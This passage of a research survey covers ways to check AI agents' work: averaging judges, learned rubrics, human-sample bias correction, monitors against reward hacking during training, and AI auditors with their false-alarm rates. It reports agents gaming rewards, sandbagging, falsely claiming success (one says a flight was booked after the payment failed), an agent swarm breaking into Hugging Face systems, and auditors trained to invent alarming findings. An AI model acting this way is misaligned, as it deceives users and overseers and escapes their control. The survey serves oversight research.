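If each judge's typical error is 2 points, averaging four judges with unrelated errors reduces it to 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges reduces it only to 1.6, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 1.4. Adding a much worse judge can increase the error. Averaging a judge whose typical error is 1 point with an independent one whose typical error is 3 points gives a typical error of 1.6, so it is better to use the first judge alone.

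This explains how the best single proxy could beat an average, but not how an average could leave the reward model worse than before reinforcement learning. Noise alone doesn't seem to explain that, because Qiu and colleagues describe the smallest proxy's early feedback as essentially random, yet the model trained with it still reached 72.25%. Something else may have gone wrong in the runs that used an average. The result is a good reason to test a combination before training on it, but not to rule out combinations. Varied verifiers did help in the experiments by Lifshitz and colleagues, where the verifiers chose among finished answers and no model was trained on their votes.

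### Rubrics learned from past mistakes

A generic rubric may not tell a judge which evidence to look for. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (August 2026) presented RubricForge, which rewrites a rubric using runs with known outcomes. The judge scores a few runs, and a language model reads the ones the judge got wrong, along with the correct verdicts. The model then revises the rubric to describe evidence visible in the transcript, such as a tool's error message. After many revisions, RubricForge keeps the rubric that agrees best with the known outcomes on a separate set of runs.

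Producing the new rubric for a set of customer service tasks took 111 labelled runs and about 200 calls to the judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then tested the rubric on 62 new runs, 52 of which had failed. The judge wrongly passed nine of these failures with the generic rubric and six with the new one. In one of the three that only the new rubric caught, the agent told the customer that the flight was booked, even though the booking tool had reported that the payment didn't add up.

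The new rubric reduced false passes from nine to six, a drop of a third, although Quinn and colleagues say that it over-credits about half as often. The two versions of the judge disagreed on only those three runs, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.248). Both versions passed just two of the ten successful runs, so six of the eight runs that passed under the new rubric were failures. On a set of online shopping tasks, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The new rubric ranked the shopping runs slightly better, but its scores were further from the true ones.

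The idea could still be useful with a stronger judge, and people can read and correct the resulting rubric. Simply showing the judge four labelled examples was much worse, raising false passes on the customer service tasks to 17. The labels came from database checks, so the rubric was built to predict task success. Developers would need reports labelled by readers to build a rubric that reflects what readers want from a rent report.

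### Updating the rubric with the agent

An agent's mistakes change during training, so a fixed rubric may stop covering them. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) trains the model that writes the rubric at the same time as the agent, which answers questions that take several searches. For each action, the rubric model reads the question and the steps so far, writes three criteria, scores the action on each from −1 to 1 and averages the scores. One criterion for an early search might be whether it looks for the right person, and one for the final answer might be whether the evidence supports it.

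Both models then learn from the same attempts. The agent's update favours actions whose own and later scores add up to more than the average for that stage of a search. The loss for the rubric model is essentially

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\sum_t s_t - R\right)^2 + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $s_t$ is the score for action $t$, and $R$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. If the three actions behind a correct answer score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, they add up to 0.8, and training raises them slightly. The KL penalty keeps the wording of the rubrics close to what the model wrote before this stage, when it had learned from examples by GPT-5.4. Without the penalty, it could fill the rubrics with meaningless words that happened to produce convenient scores.

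*ARCO* answered more questions correctly than every rival method on three datasets and with two small models, beating the best rival by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, or 4 to 14 questions out of 500. Replacing its changing criteria with three fixed ones lowered accuracy on one dataset from 42.8% to 38.0%. None of the ablations kept the rubric model frozen while the agent trained, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from updating the two together. The method also takes more computation than training the agent alone, because the rubric model must assess every action and learn from the results.

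In *ARCO*, the answer key ties the scores to the task and the KL penalty keeps the rubrics readable, but neither ties the scores or rubrics to human ratings. The answer key also fixes only the sum of the scores. Scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 fit a correct answer as well as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 do, so the rubric model could give the most credit to the wrong action.

The rent reports have no answer key to supply $R$. If another judge supplied it, the rubric model would learn that judge's errors and pass them on to the agents. The two could then agree more and more closely on a standard that readers don't share. To prevent this, developers could use human ratings of some new reports as $R$ in every round, and keep other rated reports out of training to test the rubric model.

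### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A small number of human ratings can correct a judge's average without changing the judge. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 transcripts and gives them an average of 7.0 out of 10. People rate a random 100 of them, and on those 100 the judge's scores are 1.2 points higher than theirs on average. The best estimate of what people would give all 2,000 is then 7.0 − 1.2 = 5.8. In general,

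$$\hat\mu = \bar J_N - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i - H_i), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}$$

where $\bar J_N$ is the judge's average on all $N$ transcripts, $J_i$ and $H_i$ are the judge's and human scores for the $i$th of the $n$ sampled transcripts, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences between them. The second square root is there because the sample covers part of the 2,000, and it makes little difference when the sample is small.

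If the differences between the judge's ratings and people's have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/10 × 0.975, or about 0.15, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5 to 6.1. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, people would have to rate about 170 transcripts to get the same precision without the judge. Using the judge saves work only if the differences vary less than the human ratings do. If the differences had a standard deviation of 2.5, developers would do better to ignore the judge and average the 100 human ratings.

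The correction removes the judge's average bias from a reported result, but it doesn't improve the training signal. Subtracting 1.2 from every score leaves the ranking of the transcripts unchanged, and training that compares outputs with their group average would give the same updates. The sample that people rate also has to be random, because if they rated only the highest-scoring transcripts, they would mostly see those that the judge overrates, and the correction would be too large.

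Developers also have to draw a new sample as the agents change. Suppose further training raises the judge's average to 8.0, while the true gap grows from 1.2 to 2.4. Subtracting the old gap would give 6.8, a full point above the team's earlier real average of 5.8, even though the real average had fallen to 5.6. A correction based on the untrained agent would also have been too small in the *SOTOPIA-π* experiment. GPT-4 rated that agent 0.36 points higher than people did. Subtracting 0.36 from its rating of the fully trained agent would have given 5.35, but people gave that agent 4.29.

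The training record alone can't show whether a verifier is accepting wrong responses. In simulations with a small neural network, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the verifier accepted more and more of the network's responses while the share of correct ones eventually fell. The same record of rewards was also consistent with several different histories of correctness, which only an audit of actual responses could tell apart. In the simulations, auditing more of the exploits (wrong responses that the verifier accepted) left fewer of them at the end of training.

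Frequent sampling takes a lot of rating time. At 54 minutes for each rent report, rating 100 transcripts would take 90 hours. Small changes are also hard to detect. If each round has a standard error of 0.15, the standard error of the change between two rounds is about 0.21, so a fall of 0.2 could not be distinguished from sampling error. Detecting it reliably would take more than 400 ratings per round. A sample of 100 can detect a one-point drop, which is about the size of the error in the *SOTOPIA-π* example.

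### Monitoring for reward hacking during training

People can't review outputs fast enough to check every training step, so developers can also have a monitor look for reward hacking in each output. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested two kinds of monitor, a language model judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained). When the monitor flagged an output, the training program either lowered that output's reward or left it out of training.

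The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with known loopholes. The model could pass coding problems without solving them, earn partial credit in medical chats by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and score well on biographies by adding many facts, true or not. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and set most monitors to wrongly flag 5% of honest outputs on test data.

With simple penalties, most runs on the coding task still ended in reward hacking, even when the monitors had been accurate before training. The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random and were right only 70% or 90% of the time. These did as well as or better than real monitors with the same or higher initial accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. The pattern of a monitor's errors therefore mattered more than how many it made on a fixed test set.

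More capable judges were about as accurate as less capable ones before training, but lost less accuracy during it. Without any monitor, all ten runs on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with six out of ten on easier ones. This agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found about hard problems.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, accepting more false alarms, and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge. When they used the probe, they dropped flagged outputs instead of penalising them. The table shows how each monitor changed the rate of reward hacking compared with unmonitored training.

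| Task | Monitor | Simple version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower |

In the medical chats, both improved monitors reduced the rate to that of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in correct answers. These are large effects over repeated runs, so this is the best experimental evidence for any remedy in this section. But the researchers studied only one small model and knew every loophole in advance. They warn that a monitor can't replace a well-designed task.

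A second judge may not be a fully independent check on the first. In some of the coding runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges not used in training, on the same outputs. Human ratings would have been a better check.

### AI auditors and their false alarms

Developers can also use language models to audit transcripts after a run, which may be the only practical way to read everything a large team of agents produces. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned that its AI auditors often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. Judges in *AgentRewardBench* made a similar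 error when they accepted agents' own accounts and gave them too much credit.

In the October pilot study *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested auditors on METR's collection of agent transcripts, some of which people had labelled for misbehaviour. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Catching a larger share of cases also produced more false alarms. They conclude that auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not reliable enough when it is essential to catch nearly every case.

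Because most transcripts contain no misbehaviour, an auditor with a false positive rate of only 5% can raise more false alarms than correct ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In 10,000 such sessions, an auditor that caught every case and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise 200 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only 29% of its alarms would be correct. In training data for the model *Occamy-1.0* (2026), an audit of 4,352 runs confirmed just four cases of reward hacking, all on the same task. At the same false positive rate, an auditor that caught all four would also have raised about 217 false alarms.

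A stricter threshold reduces the problem. *hacktrace* (2026) tested detectors on code at a false positive rate of 1%, using labels that an independent person had partly checked. One detector caught 92% of the shortcuts overall, but only 71% on tasks where the agent could edit the tests. In the example of 10,000 sessions, a detector that caught 92% at this false positive rate would find 184 of the 200 real cases and raise 98 false alarms, so 65% of its alarms would be correct.

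Developers can estimate how common misbehaviour is without investigating every alarm. If an auditor flags a share $a$ of all transcripts, catches a share $t$ of the real cases and has a false positive rate of $f$, the share with real misbehaviour is

$$p = \frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

The auditor with 690 alarms flagged 6.9% of the sessions. With a 5% false positive rate, the estimated share of sessions containing misbehaviour is (6.9 − 5)/(100 − 5), or 2%. If the false positive rate on these sessions was actually 6%, the estimate falls to about 1%. For rare behaviour, even this use of auditors requires people to check a random sample of the flagged and unflagged transcripts from the current system.

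False alarms are also not spread evenly across honest work. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts alarms on honest failures separately from alarms on honest successes, and reports that a more capable monitor is better at telling an honest failure from reward hacking. This matters for a team of agents that is still learning, because most of its honest work on hard tasks will fail.

Training an auditor can also teach it to exploit its reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded auditors for single investigations, using either a score for how concerning the findings were or a check on whether the auditor had found a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The training also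 had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false positives low.

### An order for the checks

The experiments above trained or judged single agents, so a team builder has to treat the results as a guide. The cheapest and best-supported checks can come first:

1. Have people rate a random sample of the team's current work, without showing them the judge's scores. The correction to the judge's average depends only on random sampling, so it works for teams as well as for single agents. The ratings also provide the labels for the next two steps.

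2. Choose a judge and improve its rubric using some of these ratings, then test it on the rest. A stronger judge is the better investment, since Wong and colleagues found that such judges held up better in training, while the case for RubricForge rests on three transcripts.

3. Add another evaluator only if the average is closer to the human ratings than the best evaluator alone. Because the average can still fail in training, as it did for Qiu and colleagues, try it in a short run first.

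4. Before full training, close known loopholes, include some easier problems and set up a sensitive monitor. The evidence comes from repeated runs on three tasks, but with only one small model.

5. During training, draw a new human sample at regular intervals, and stop if the corrected average falls while the judge's average keeps rising. The *SOTOPIA* studies show how far the two can separate, although their human samples were small.

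6. Run an AI auditor over all the transcripts, and have people check some that it flagged and some that it didn't. Hall and Thompson's results support using it to find cases for review, but not to clear everything it passes.

7. Leave an evaluator that changes with the agents until last. *ARCO* has shown small gains on questions with an answer key but has not been compared with human ratings, and each update to the evaluator would require a new human sample to check it.
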